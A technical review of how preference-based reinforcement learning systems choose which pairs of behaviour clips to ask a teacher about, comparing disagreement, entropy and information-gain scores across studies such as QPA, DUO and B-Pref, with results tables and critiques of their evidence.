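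Yang and colleagues allowed only ten queries per task, with 50-step segments. Both columns below use the same method for training the policy and are meant to differ only in how the system picks queries. The figures after ± show the spread over five runs.

| Meta-World task | Uniform sampling | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 71.9 ± 9.0 | 78.5 ± 17.8 |
| Button Press Wall | 77.2 ± 0.8 | 67.4 ± 5.4 |
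| Door Close | 72.3 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.7 |
| Faucet Close | 59.4 ± 8.5 | 48.7 ± 0.6 |
| Peg Insert Side | 13.8 ± 4.4 | 9.7 ± 8.5 |
| Reach | 83.3 ± 0.1 | 86.6 ± 0.1 |
| Sweep | 28.7 ± 1.8 | 18.2 ± 2.9 |

Uniform sampling averages 58.1 and disagreement averages 56.8. On individual tasks, however, the differences are often larger than the spread, with disagreement 16 points ahead on Door Close and 10.5 behind on Sweep. Disagreement seems to have helped on some of these tasks and hurt on others.

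The small budget may be part of the reason. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of initial queries on Halfcheetah, disagreement had its largest lead with 50 and smaller leads with 25 and 100. They suggest that 25 answers are too few for the ensemble to estimate disagreement well, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting queries. Ten answers may also be too few. But disagreement did well in the mazes with 10 or 15, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation.

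Yang and colleagues also tested their own selection rule, which averaged 83.5 on the same seven tasks. It trains a value function, which predicts long-run reward, for each reward model. If $V_i(\tau)$ is the value that member $i$ assigns to trajectory $\tau$, the rule looks for the two trajectories and two members that maximise

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

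Rearranging the terms gives the difference between the gaps that members $i$ and $j$ predict, which is still a form of disagreement. This score uses long-run values where B-Pref's uses the rewards within a segment, and it compares gaps instead of probabilities. The poor result for ordinary disagreement therefore doesn't show that ensembles are useless for choosing queries, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

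The main comparison in OPRIDE includes a disagreement-based version of Shin and colleagues' method. On ten Meta-World tasks, this version averaged 30.4 and OPRIDE averaged 65.3. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through mazes, it averaged 27.1 and OPRIDE averaged 56.8. These comparisons are less useful for judging disagreement because OPRIDE also changes how the policy learns from the predicted rewards.

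*UBP2* also changes several things at once. It uses a different score, and it ranks pairs from the agent's whole stored experience instead of from a sampled pool. It describes uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage sampling as "largely reward-agnostic". That is loose, because disagreement and entropy are both computed from predicted rewards, although neither measures whether either clip shows good behaviour.

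### Tasks that hardly need a reward

A test of query selection is informative only if the agent needs a good reward model to perform well. Shin and colleagues checked whether this holds by replacing the true reward with zero or with the same constant at every step. On many standard offline datasets, the policy did about as well as it did with the true reward. With expert recordings of Halfcheetah, a constant reward produced a return of 511, compared with 468 for the true reward.

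This can happen because offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the main algorithm in these experiments, imitates recorded actions and gives each one a weight of

$$\exp(A/\beta),$$

where $A$ is how much better the action turned out than expected and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, $A$ is zero, every weight is 1, and the policy just copies the recordings. With expert recordings, copying may be all it needs to do.

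Shin and colleagues therefore focus on the five tasks in the table above where, by their measure, a trivial reward reduced performance by at least 20%. The drop was 20.0% on Halfcheetah with random recordings and 25% on Kitchen-Complete. It was 58% to 87% on the two mazes and Flow Merge, so those three tasks are the best tests of the learned reward. Disagreement did better in both mazes but worse on Flow Merge.

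The other 11 datasets fall below the threshold, so results on them are much weaker evidence about the value of disagreement. Disagreement's largest lead over uniform sampling in the study, 176.4 to 104.3, comes from the expert Halfcheetah recordings, where training with a constant reward beat training with the true one.

OPRIDE has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere and reached 81.9 on Push Wall and 57.5 on Push. The disagreement baseline scored 7.4 and 10.6, so its learned reward appears to have been worse than no reward at all. On Sweep, zero reward scored 29.0, compared with 28.7 for ten uniformly sampled queries and 18.2 for ten queries chosen by disagreement. The gap between the two query methods may therefore show which reward model harmed the policy less.

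### Does information gain do better than disagreement?

With an ensemble, disagreement had the higher average on 10 of the 16 datasets and information gain on 6. Disagreement, measured as vote variance, did slightly better even though it ignores how confident the members are.

This advantage depended on the algorithm that trained the policy. Shin and colleagues repeated some experiments with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the long-run value of each action, with cautious estimates for actions not in the recordings.

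| Maze and policy algorithm | Uniform sampling | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze, AWR | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-Umaze, CQL | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 |
| Maze2D-Medium, AWR | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Maze2D-Medium, CQL | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 |

Disagreement was the best of the three with AWR and the worst with CQL. The system asks all its queries before it trains the policy, so switching to CQL can't have changed which pairs a score selects. The reversal must come from how each algorithm uses the learned rewards, or from chance, since there were only three runs. Shin and colleagues suspect complex interactions between query selection and policy learning. Either way, the finding that disagreement beats information gain does not carry over from one algorithm to another.

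They also replaced the ensemble with 30 dropout passes. With AWR, disagreement from dropout beat uniform sampling on only 4 of the 16 datasets and tied on one, while information gain from dropout beat uniform sampling on 6. Yet on all six tasks where they measured the reward model's accuracy, ten rounds of dropout-disagreement queries made it more accurate on held-out preferences than ten rounds of uniform queries. With the ensemble on Flow Merge, disagreement similarly raised accuracy from 0.841 to 0.881 but lowered the policy's score by 21 points.

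Information gain might have an advantage in smaller ensembles, because three votes can only be unanimous or split two to one. Shin and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot. With three members, the return was 1,089 for information gain and 1,025 for disagreement. With seven, disagreement led by 1,116 to 1,092, and with 14, information gain led again by 1,129 to 1,100. The first result fits the argument about split votes, but the dataset was poor for this test because a constant reward had reached 1,193 on the same recordings, more than any of these ensembles.

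### Entropy and the length of the segments

*LEMUR* returns to an agent that learns while it acts. In its version of Cheetah, two scripted teachers weight the two parts of the reward differently, one 60:40 and the other 40:60. A separate reward model learns from each teacher. Each model is a single network by default, so the entropy score was probably single-predictor entropy. Over five runs, the agent did consistently but only slightly better when the tenth of candidate pairs with the highest entropy was chosen than when pairs were sampled uniformly.

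*LEMUR* concludes that how much behaviour a query covers matters significantly more than which segments it contains. With 300 queries per teacher, it compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. The agents with shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while the agent with 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving.

This conclusion depends on the range of lengths tested. In 300 queries, a teacher sees 30,000 steps of behaviour if segments are 50 steps long, but only 600 if they are one step long. It isn't surprising that this fiftyfold difference has a larger effect than the method of choosing queries. Because the experiment holds the number of queries constant, longer segments would also take a person more time to watch. A fairer test for human teachers would keep viewing time equal by comparing many short clips with fewer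 long ones.

The experiment may also have limited what entropy sampling could achieve, because all the queries come from 100,000 steps that the agent recorded while exploring, before it had learned from any preference. Neither method could therefore select behaviour from the trained policies. The agent also maintains six policies, and the learning curves show the best return for each teacher among recent episodes, so they might not show it if one sampling method improved the typical policy but not the best one.

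*LEMUR* compared entropy with uniform sampling at only one segment length, and the result might differ with shorter segments, which usually have smaller predicted gaps. It also used three reward models per teacher in one experiment, but not to test disagreement sampling.

### When people answered the queries

Shin and colleagues recruited six people to answer queries about Maze2D-Medium. Retraining an ensemble between queries would have kept them waiting, so each person answered 100 random queries in advance. Each sampling method then picked 15 of those answers to train on. The table shows the resulting returns. A policy trained on the true reward would have a return of 134.6.

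| Source of answers | Uniform sampling | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's 100 answers, average over six people | 119.8 | 117.3 | 116.8 |
| All 600 answers together | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 |

Uniform sampling gave a higher return than disagreement for four of the six people. Disagreement did better for the other two, in one case by just 0.01. The main text says that disagreement performed best in the user study, but that claim is based on the 0.1-point difference with all the answers combined.

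Shin and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small number of candidates, since picking 15 queries from 100 leaves fewer than seven candidates per selected query. That may explain the individual results, but the combined set had 40 candidates per selected query, four times the usual ten, and disagreement still only matched uniform sampling.

Human error is another possible explanation, since people may make more mistakes when the score selects pairs that are hard to tell apart. The study didn't measure how often people's answers contradicted the true reward, so we don't know whether this happened. The study is also too small, with six people and one task, to show that disagreement sampling generally fails with human teachers.

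### Did disagreement "reliably" do best in B-Pref?

In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) justify using disagreement by saying it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the methods in B-Pref. The expanded version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, repeats the sentence.

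B-Pref compared sampling methods only on Quadruped, and it reported that disagreement and entropy both did well without naming a winner. Its written findings therefore don't show that disagreement reliably scores highest across tasks. Readers may think otherwise because Lee and colleagues used disagreement for every algorithm in their main benchmark, but they did so to make the comparison between algorithms fair, which isn't evidence that disagreement was best.

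The two later papers use disagreement sampling in all their experiments, so they can't supply the missing evidence. They change the reward model so that it also learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. This lets it train on all of the agent's experience, including steps that no teacher has judged. On Walker with 50 answers, this raised the normalised return from 0.21 to 0.66. Both results used the same sampling method, so a large improvement was possible without a better selection score.

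PEBBLE's comparison on Walker and Cheetah used 1,400 answers, which left little room for better queries to help. Metcalf and colleagues report that PEBBLE with disagreement sampling reached only 0.34 on Walker and 0.40 on Cheetah with 100 answers, so there is plenty of room for improvement at that budget. An experiment comparing disagreement, entropy and uniform sampling with 100 answers could show whether the disagreement and entropy scores really don't matter on these simpler robots.

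The expanded version also trains agents from camera images, again using only disagreement. Lee and colleagues had left images out of B-Pref because learning to interpret them is a separate problem that could affect the results. It could also affect the disagreement scores, since ensemble members that would otherwise agree on which behaviour is better may disagree about a pair because they have learned to interpret the images differently.

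## Why can a high-scoring query fail to improve the policy?

The answer to a query can make the reward model more accurate without improving the policy. On Flow Merge, Shin and colleagues found that disagreement sampling raised the reward model's accuracy but lowered the policy's score. Both disagreement and entropy scoring can waste answers in this way, either by choosing clips of behaviour the agent no longer produces or by putting several versions of the same comparison in one batch.

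### Uncertainty about abandoned behaviour

An off-policy agent keeps clips from earlier stages of its training. Suppose a robot spent its first 50,000 steps rolling on the floor and now walks. The teacher has judged few rolls, so the reward models may disagree about which of two rolls is better, with an average prediction near 0.5. The pair would then score high on both disagreement and mean-prediction entropy. The teacher's answer would train the reward models on rolling but not on the walk that the agent is trying to improve.

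Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this problem explains why elaborate selection methods often barely beat random choice. They say that when few answers are available, the reward model should be accurate in the states the current policy visits rather than mediocre everywhere.

They support this with an error bound. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the policy $\pi$ produces. Let $Q$ be the true long-run reward of taking an action and then following $\pi$, and $\hat Q$ the agent's estimate of it. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step on average over $d^\pi$, and fitting $\hat Q$ adds an average error of at most $\alpha$, then

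$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big|Q - \hat Q\big| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The first term adds up the reward errors at every future step, $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow into a value error of 1. Errors on behaviour outside $d^\pi$ do not appear in the bound at all.

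Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition. Its derivation works only if one more step of the policy leaves $d^\pi$ unchanged. More importantly, the bound covers only actions the policy already takes, but improving the policy requires comparing them with actions it doesn't take yet.

### How QPA chooses its queries

Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), modifies PEBBLE's loop as follows:

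1. QPA keeps a small buffer of the agent's most recent trajectories, usually ten.
2. In each feedback session, it draws pairs of 50-step segments from this buffer at random. It uses one reward model and no uncertainty score.
3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets (35 to 45 steps) out of each answered pair, gives them all the teacher's answer, and trains the reward model on them.
4. It recomputes the reward of all stored experience, as PEBBLE does.
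5. It trains the policy on batches drawn half from the recent buffer and half from the whole replay buffer. Once the teacher has answered the last query, it returns to drawing from the whole buffer.

On the locomotion tasks, the ten trajectories QPA draws its queries from cover 10,000 steps. Walker and Cheetah have a feedback session every 20,000 steps, so all of QPA's queries on those robots show behaviour from after the previous session. The PEBBLE baseline, which picks pairs by disagreement among three models, has a query buffer of 100, apparently also in trajectories. On Walker, that would reach back about five sessions. The experiment therefore seems to compare very recent behaviour with fairly recent behaviour, a smaller contrast than you would expect from the argument about abandoned behaviour.

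The table shows seven of the 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues tested. The figures are average returns for the standing, walking and running tasks and success rates for the two arm tasks, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
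| Cheetah, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running, 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Drawer Open, 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Door Open, 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Its lead over PEBBLE is more than four times the standard error of the difference on Walker, slightly less than one standard error on Quadruped (walking), and about a quarter of one on Drawer Open.

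### Did the queries cause the improvement?

These results don't isolate the effect of query choice, because QPA also changes the number of reward models, the reward model's training data and the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues therefore ran PEBBLE with QPA's query selection but none of its other changes, on Walker (walking and running) and Cheetah. The current policy was then much more likely to take the actions shown in the queried clips, and the agents' returns rose considerably. The choice of queries evidently matters on these two robots with 100 answers, although Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from disagreement or entropy there with 1,400 answers.

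However, this test changes two things at once by replacing disagreement sampling from an older pool with uniform sampling from a newer one. Running disagreement sampling on the newer pool would show whether the score still helps when all the candidates are recent.

A small navigation experiment separates the effects a little better. An agent on a plane had to reach a goal in the corner, and the teacher answered eight queries about five-step clips. Uniform and disagreement sampling both tended to pick clips from places that the current policy no longer visited, and both did worse than choosing recent clips. Recency therefore helped even when compared with uniform sampling, which also uses no score. However, the task was very simple, and eight answers are few.

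Hu and colleagues also provided 100 human answers on Cheetah, from two people, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did.

Misalignment can't explain every disappointing result. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods avoid it because their queries already concern the current policy's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used an on-policy method and drew candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, but they still found that choosing pairs by disagreement impaired performance on some tasks.

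### Can a question about old behaviour prevent a later mistake?

The case for asking only about recent clips assumes that the reward model's other errors can be corrected later. This is reasonable if the model overrates a behaviour, because the agent moves towards it, clips of it enter the recent buffer, and the teacher's answers lower its estimated reward. But if the model underrates a behaviour, the agent avoids it, and the teacher may never see it again. For example, a robot that stopped hopping after a few misleading early answers could keep shuffling for the rest of its training.

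Old clips also affect the policy directly, because PEBBLE's agent keeps learning from them. A wrong reward for behaviour the agent has abandoned still affects its value estimates. QPA's half-and-half batches reduce this effect but don't remove it.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) argues that QPA goes too far, leaving blind spots in the reward model that can trap the agent in a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves). It produces new variety instead of returning to old clips, by training several agents at once and giving them a bonus for visiting states that identify which agent is acting. An agent gets the bonus only while its predicted return stays above a set fraction of a reference agent's. The teacher then compares clips from different agents.

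Another experiment gave each agent its own member of a reward-model ensemble instead of the bonus. The agents behaved much like QPA's single agent because the reward models had become too similar. Such convergence also undermines disagreement sampling, because the members' disagreement can no longer show which parts of the reward the answers left undetermined.

Other methods look for a compromise:

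- Zhu et al., in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, focus on unfamiliar behaviour close to the current policy, where a wrong reward can mislead the next update. They make the agent explore there and mix familiar with unfamiliar trajectories in the queries.
- *DAPPER* (2025) compares the current policy with a past one, and favours past policies whose behaviour is easy to tell apart from the current one.
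- In their theoretical analysis, Yang and colleagues use pessimistic value estimates to narrow the choice to a set of candidate policies. They then compare the two whose values are most uncertain, so a query can be relevant even if the current policy would never produce it.

Hu and colleagues found that performance on locomotion tasks declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer. This is good evidence against querying random old clips. It is weaker evidence against querying old clips whose predicted reward is high but uncertain, which are the most likely to reveal an underrated behaviour. *UBP2* ranks pairs across the whole buffer to find such clips. Recent clips seem the better choice for an agent that is still improving steadily on a small query budget. The case for older clips is stronger when the agent has stopped improving and still performs poorly.

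### A batch of near-copies

Restricting queries to recent behaviour makes repetition more likely. Two random 50-step clips from ten episodes of 1,000 steps overlap about 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 100 episodes. In a pool of 1,000 candidate pairs, both clips of one pair would overlap with those of another in about 100 cases with ten episodes, but in only about one case with 100 episodes. Clips of a steady gait can also look alike without overlapping. Hu and colleagues found that shrinking the buffer from ten trajectories to five did not always help, and suggest that the clips may have become too similar.

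Scoring makes this worse because near-copies get nearly the same score, so if one ranks near the top, the others usually do too.

For example, pair B in the earlier table has member probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.50, and pair C has 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30. Suppose we add a near-copy of B, made by shifting both clips by a couple of steps, and it gets the same three probabilities. The teacher has time for two queries.

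| Batch | Sum of the separate information gains | Information gain of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| B and its near-copy | 0.95 bits | 0.73 bits |
| B and C | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

Disagreement, mean-prediction entropy and information gain all rank the near-copy above C, so each selects the first batch, even though the second would give the system more information. The calculation assumes that the teacher answers the two queries independently, with some randomness. If the teacher always gave the near-copy the same answer as B, the second answer would add nothing, and the first batch would provide only 0.48 bits.

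Refitting the ensemble after every answer largely avoids redundant queries, because the answer to one query also changes the score of its near-copy. But a person then has to wait between questions. Redundancy also occurs outside robotics. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty led to redundant queries when they collected preferences about language-model responses.

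### DUO

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, address both problems with one procedure, named for its diverse, uncertain and on-policy queries:

1. For each stored trajectory $\tau$, DUO adds up the log probabilities that the current policy assigns to its actions, $O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.
2. It converts these sums to standard scores (distances from the mean in standard deviations), replaces negative scores with zero, and draws trajectories in proportion to the result. Trajectories with scores of 2, 1 and −0.5 would have relative chances of 2, 1 and 0.
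3. It cuts the drawn trajectories into segments, pairs them at random, and discards every pair on which all the ensemble members prefer the same segment.
4. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest member probability, $\max_i p_i - \min_i p_i$, and keeps the top ones.
5. It describes each of these pairs by the predicted reward difference at every step, groups similar pairs with K-means clustering, and sends the teacher the pair nearest the centre of each group.

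QPA measures a trajectory's relevance by its age. Under DUO, relevance depends on whether the current policy would act the same way, so an old trajectory can still qualify.

The measure in step 4 captures epistemic uncertainty, and Feng and colleagues choose it because it suits small ensembles. With three members, it is very close to disagreement. If the highest and lowest probabilities differ by $r$, the variance lies between $r^2/6$ and $2r^2/9$, depending on the third member's probability. The two scores can order a pair of candidates differently only if their values of $r$ differ by less than about 15%. Step 3 departs more from plain disagreement sampling because it removes unanimous pairs, however widely their probabilities vary.

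DUO's clustering step compares predicted rewards, whereas the coverage sampling in B-Pref compared states and did not beat uniform sampling. DUO can therefore ignore differences in movement that do not affect the predicted reward. But it may merge two unrelated comparisons if the reward model predicts the same differences for both. Like coverage sampling, it is also sensitive to the order of the two segments unless the system fixes that order first.

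### What did DUO gain?

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with QPA, PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three locomotion and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. Query budgets ranged from 200 on Walker and Cheetah to 10,000 on Sweep Into. DUO finished ahead on five of the seven tasks and slightly behind QPA on Cheetah. On Door Open, all methods ended at a similar level, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their whole budget.

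Clustering removes some of the queries in each session, so DUO spreads its query budget over a longer period, which accounts for part of its lead. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped, all of them improved, but DUO still did best.

DUO's ablation removed the on-policy, uncertainty and diversity steps in turn and showed that each one contributed to performance. This suggests that a measure of ensemble disagreement is still useful after the system has favoured relevant trajectories, which helps answer a question QPA left open. Comparing DUO's scores with QPA's can't show this as clearly, because QPA also trains its policy and reward model differently. The ablation doesn't show that DUO's interval is better than variance or entropy.

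DUO also did better than nearly all the other methods with B-Pref's imperfect teachers, although QPA was slightly ahead on Quadruped with the Mistake teacher. In a separate test, one person answered 150 queries from DUO and 150 from PEBBLE to teach Quadruped to wave a hind leg. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent hardly stood up. These evaluations covered only one trained agent per method, so they give little evidence of how often training would succeed. Lee and colleagues had earlier taught a similar wave using PEBBLE with 200 queries.

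### What can theory guarantee about a batch?

K-means removes similar queries but doesn't guarantee that the remaining batch is informative. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) provides such a guarantee in a simpler setting, using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each pair of trajectories then has a vector $x$, the difference between the two trajectories' total features. A matrix $V$ records what the system has asked so far, and each query adds $xx^\top$ to it. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of $V$, which is large when the queries have covered many directions in feature space. Adding a query multiplies the determinant by

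$$1 + x^\top V^{-1} x,$$

where $x^\top V^{-1}x$ plays a similar role to the variance of the predicted reward gap.

This rule accounts for redundancy automatically. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the first query's $x$ has length 3, that query multiplies the determinant by 10. An exact copy would then multiply it by only 1.9, while a query of length 2 in a perpendicular direction would multiply it by 5. Ranking the pairs once at the start would put the copy ahead of the perpendicular query.

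Picking pairs one at a time in this way achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value of $\log\det V$ for a batch of that size. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. They assume a linear reward, a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

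The theory does not guarantee fewer queries in every case. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a worst-case result that any method needs a number of queries proportional to $T$ to keep the loss to $\sqrt T$. But in their ten runs on Cartpole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole, the version with optimal design reached the highest performance and used far fewer queries than the versions that queried every pair. That experiment did not include disagreement or entropy sampling. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to deep reward models, whose features change every time the system refits them.

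## Why do the rankings differ from task to task?

No experiment has isolated the cause. Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy helps on only some tasks, and the best-supported explanation is that random queries already train the reward model well enough on the easy ones. There is much less evidence about why disagreement might beat entropy on one task and lose on another. Several mechanisms could produce such a reversal, but the published comparisons are too small to show that it happens.

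### Is there room for improvement?

Better queries can't improve an agent that random queries have already taught to do the task well. This alone could make a selection method look useful on one task but not on another. Suppose each answer to a selected query is worth 1.5 answers to random queries on every task, and an agent's normalised return after $n$ answers to random queries is $1-e^{-n/k}$, where $k$ is 300 for an easy task and 2,000 for a hard one.

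| Task | Answers | Return, random queries | Return, selected queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Easy | 1,400 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 1,400 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With 1,400 answers, an experimenter would conclude that selection helps only on the hard task, but with 100, they would conclude nearly the opposite.

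If this explanation is right, the gain should be small with very few answers, grow with more, and then disappear as random queries approach the best possible result. The Halfcheetah result from Shin and colleagues fits this pattern, with disagreement's lead largest at 50 initial queries and smaller at 25 and 100. PEBBLE's results fit too, because the scores helped on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah, where the agents already did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

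Lee and colleagues did not define difficulty independently of their results. They call Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped "three complex environments" when presenting their main experiments, but call Walker and Cheetah "relatively simple" when reporting the sampling results. Their citation of Ibarz and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because learning Atari games from images is not obviously simpler than walking on four legs.

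The complexity of the true reward function would be a better measure of difficulty, because researchers can check it before running any experiments. Christiano and colleagues note that the reward in all their robot tasks is a quadratic function of the input features. A model could probably learn such a function from a modest number of random pairs. Tasks with more complicated rewards may benefit more from selection, but this hypothesis is untested. Researchers could also give each task the budget at which uniform sampling reaches half the true-reward return, so that every task leaves the same room for improvement.

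A lack of room for improvement can explain why a score doesn't help, but not why it does harm. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement impaired performance on some tasks, and Yang and colleagues found large losses on some robot-arm tasks. These results must have another cause, possibly irrelevant or redundant queries, or a poor ensemble.

### Is the ensemble's disagreement informative?

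Disagreement sampling misses mistakes that all the ensemble members share. It can also pick pairs on which the members differ only because of their starting weights or the order of their training batches, and labeling such a pair may do little to improve the reward model.

A small ensemble adds noise to the selection of pairs. Suppose that, across all the networks training might produce, the standard deviation of the predicted gap is 20% larger for half the candidate pairs than for the other half. Suppose also that each ensemble member's predicted gap is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that the system keeps the 10% of pairs with the highest gap variance across the ensemble. With three members, 70% of the selected pairs come from the half with the larger standard deviation, compared with 50% under random choice. With ten members, the share is 85%.

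If ensemble quality matters, a score should work better on the same tasks when its uncertainty estimates are better. Shin and colleagues' results support this, since disagreement beat uniform sampling on far more datasets with an ensemble than with dropout.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested this more thoroughly by comparing five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward model on 12 sets of recordings from walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. One was an ensemble of five networks. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, lets the network's weights vary along only 200 directions and tracks a probability distribution over them with an extended Kalman filter, which updates its estimate after each new observation. It can then draw as many reward models from this distribution as needed.

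Each method started with eight answers and then made 60 queries, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The table compares choosing queries by information gain with choosing them at random. Scores are the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over training, so higher is better. The last column, calculated from the reported differences, shows how far each method with random queries fell short of PreferenceEKF with queries chosen by information gain.

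| Source of uncertainty | Gain from selection | One-sided p-value | Shortfall with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.23 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.04 |

The tasks and the score were the same in every row, so the differences in gain must come from the methods. Dropout and the Laplace approximation had the most room for improvement but gained little or nothing. The ensemble also had a lot of room, and selection closed most of its shortfall. To gain from selection, a method therefore seems to need both room for improvement and uncertainty estimates that identify useful queries.

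Zhou and Biyik also tried disagreement and entropy. Information gain was the only score with which all five methods did at least about as well as with random queries. At least one method did worse than random with disagreement, and at least one did with entropy. This suggests that both scores are more sensitive than information gain to how a system estimates uncertainty, but it doesn't show how the two compare with each other.

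A larger ensemble does not reliably solve the problem. In a separate test with three runs per size, the final log-likelihood was −0.52 with five members, −0.48 with 75, −0.31 with 100 and −0.37 with 150. A model that always predicts 50% would score −0.69. The score did not clearly improve between five and 75 members. The better result with 100 may not come from better queries, because a larger ensemble also changes the averaged prediction.

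These differences between reward models had little effect on how well the resulting policies performed. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the recordings with each method's rewards. All the methods that selected queries led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward.

Ensemble quality could also affect which score does better. Single-predictor entropy doesn't use the spread between members, so it should do better than disagreement when the members are nearly identical and lose that advantage when their differences are informative. This is a hypothesis, since none of these control studies compares the two scores while varying ensemble quality.

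The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that scored highest on the criterion being tested. Neither choosing the comparison the model was least confident about nor choosing by ensemble variance significantly beat random choice. They conjecture that the least-confidence method favours total uncertainty, including the part that more answers cannot remove. Ensemble variance is meant to exclude that part, so the conjecture can't fully explain the results. They also warn that their setup may underestimate the benefit of active learning.

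### How do teachers answer near-ties?

A sampling method that selects many near-ties will get good labels from some teachers and almost random ones from others. We can calculate the difference from B-Pref's rules for true reward gaps of 0.2 and 3. The table assumes a tie threshold of 1 for the Equal teacher, the value B-Pref's formula gives for 50-step clips if the agent earns 200 in a 1,000-step episode. The last two columns show the predicted gap that would minimise the loss if the teacher answered the same query many times.

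| Teacher | Wrong labels, gap 0.2 | Wrong labels, gap 3 | Best-fitting gap, true gap 0.2 | Best-fitting gap, true gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 0% | As large as possible | As large as possible |
| Stoc | 45% | 5% | 0.2 | 3 |
| Mistake | 10% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Equal | None (reports a tie) | 0% | 0 | As large as possible |

Stoc follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it picks the better segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$ for the small gap and $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$ for the large one. If the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being better, one answer provides about 0.007 bits of information about which is better for the small gap and 0.72 bits for the large one. It would take roughly 100 answers about the small-gap pair to learn as much about which segment is better as from one answer about the large-gap pair.

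Stoc's answers about near-ties still help to estimate the size of the gap. After $n$ answers about one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With 100 answers, that is 0.20 for the near-tie and 0.47 for the pair with a gap of 3. We can barely tell from the answers which segment of the near-tie is better, but we can tell that the difference is small. If the reward model had predicted a gap of 3, the answers that favour the worse segment would help to correct that overestimate.

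Oracle has the opposite weakness. It always labels a near-tie correctly, but it labels a large difference the same way, so training exaggerates the small gap. Mistake picks the better segment 90% of the time at any gap, so its answers fit a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for both pairs. This exaggerates the small difference and understates the large one.

A tie from Equal still constrains the reward, even though it doesn't reveal which segment is better. In Atari games with sparse rewards, two clips often both earn zero, but Christiano and colleagues say that these ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common.

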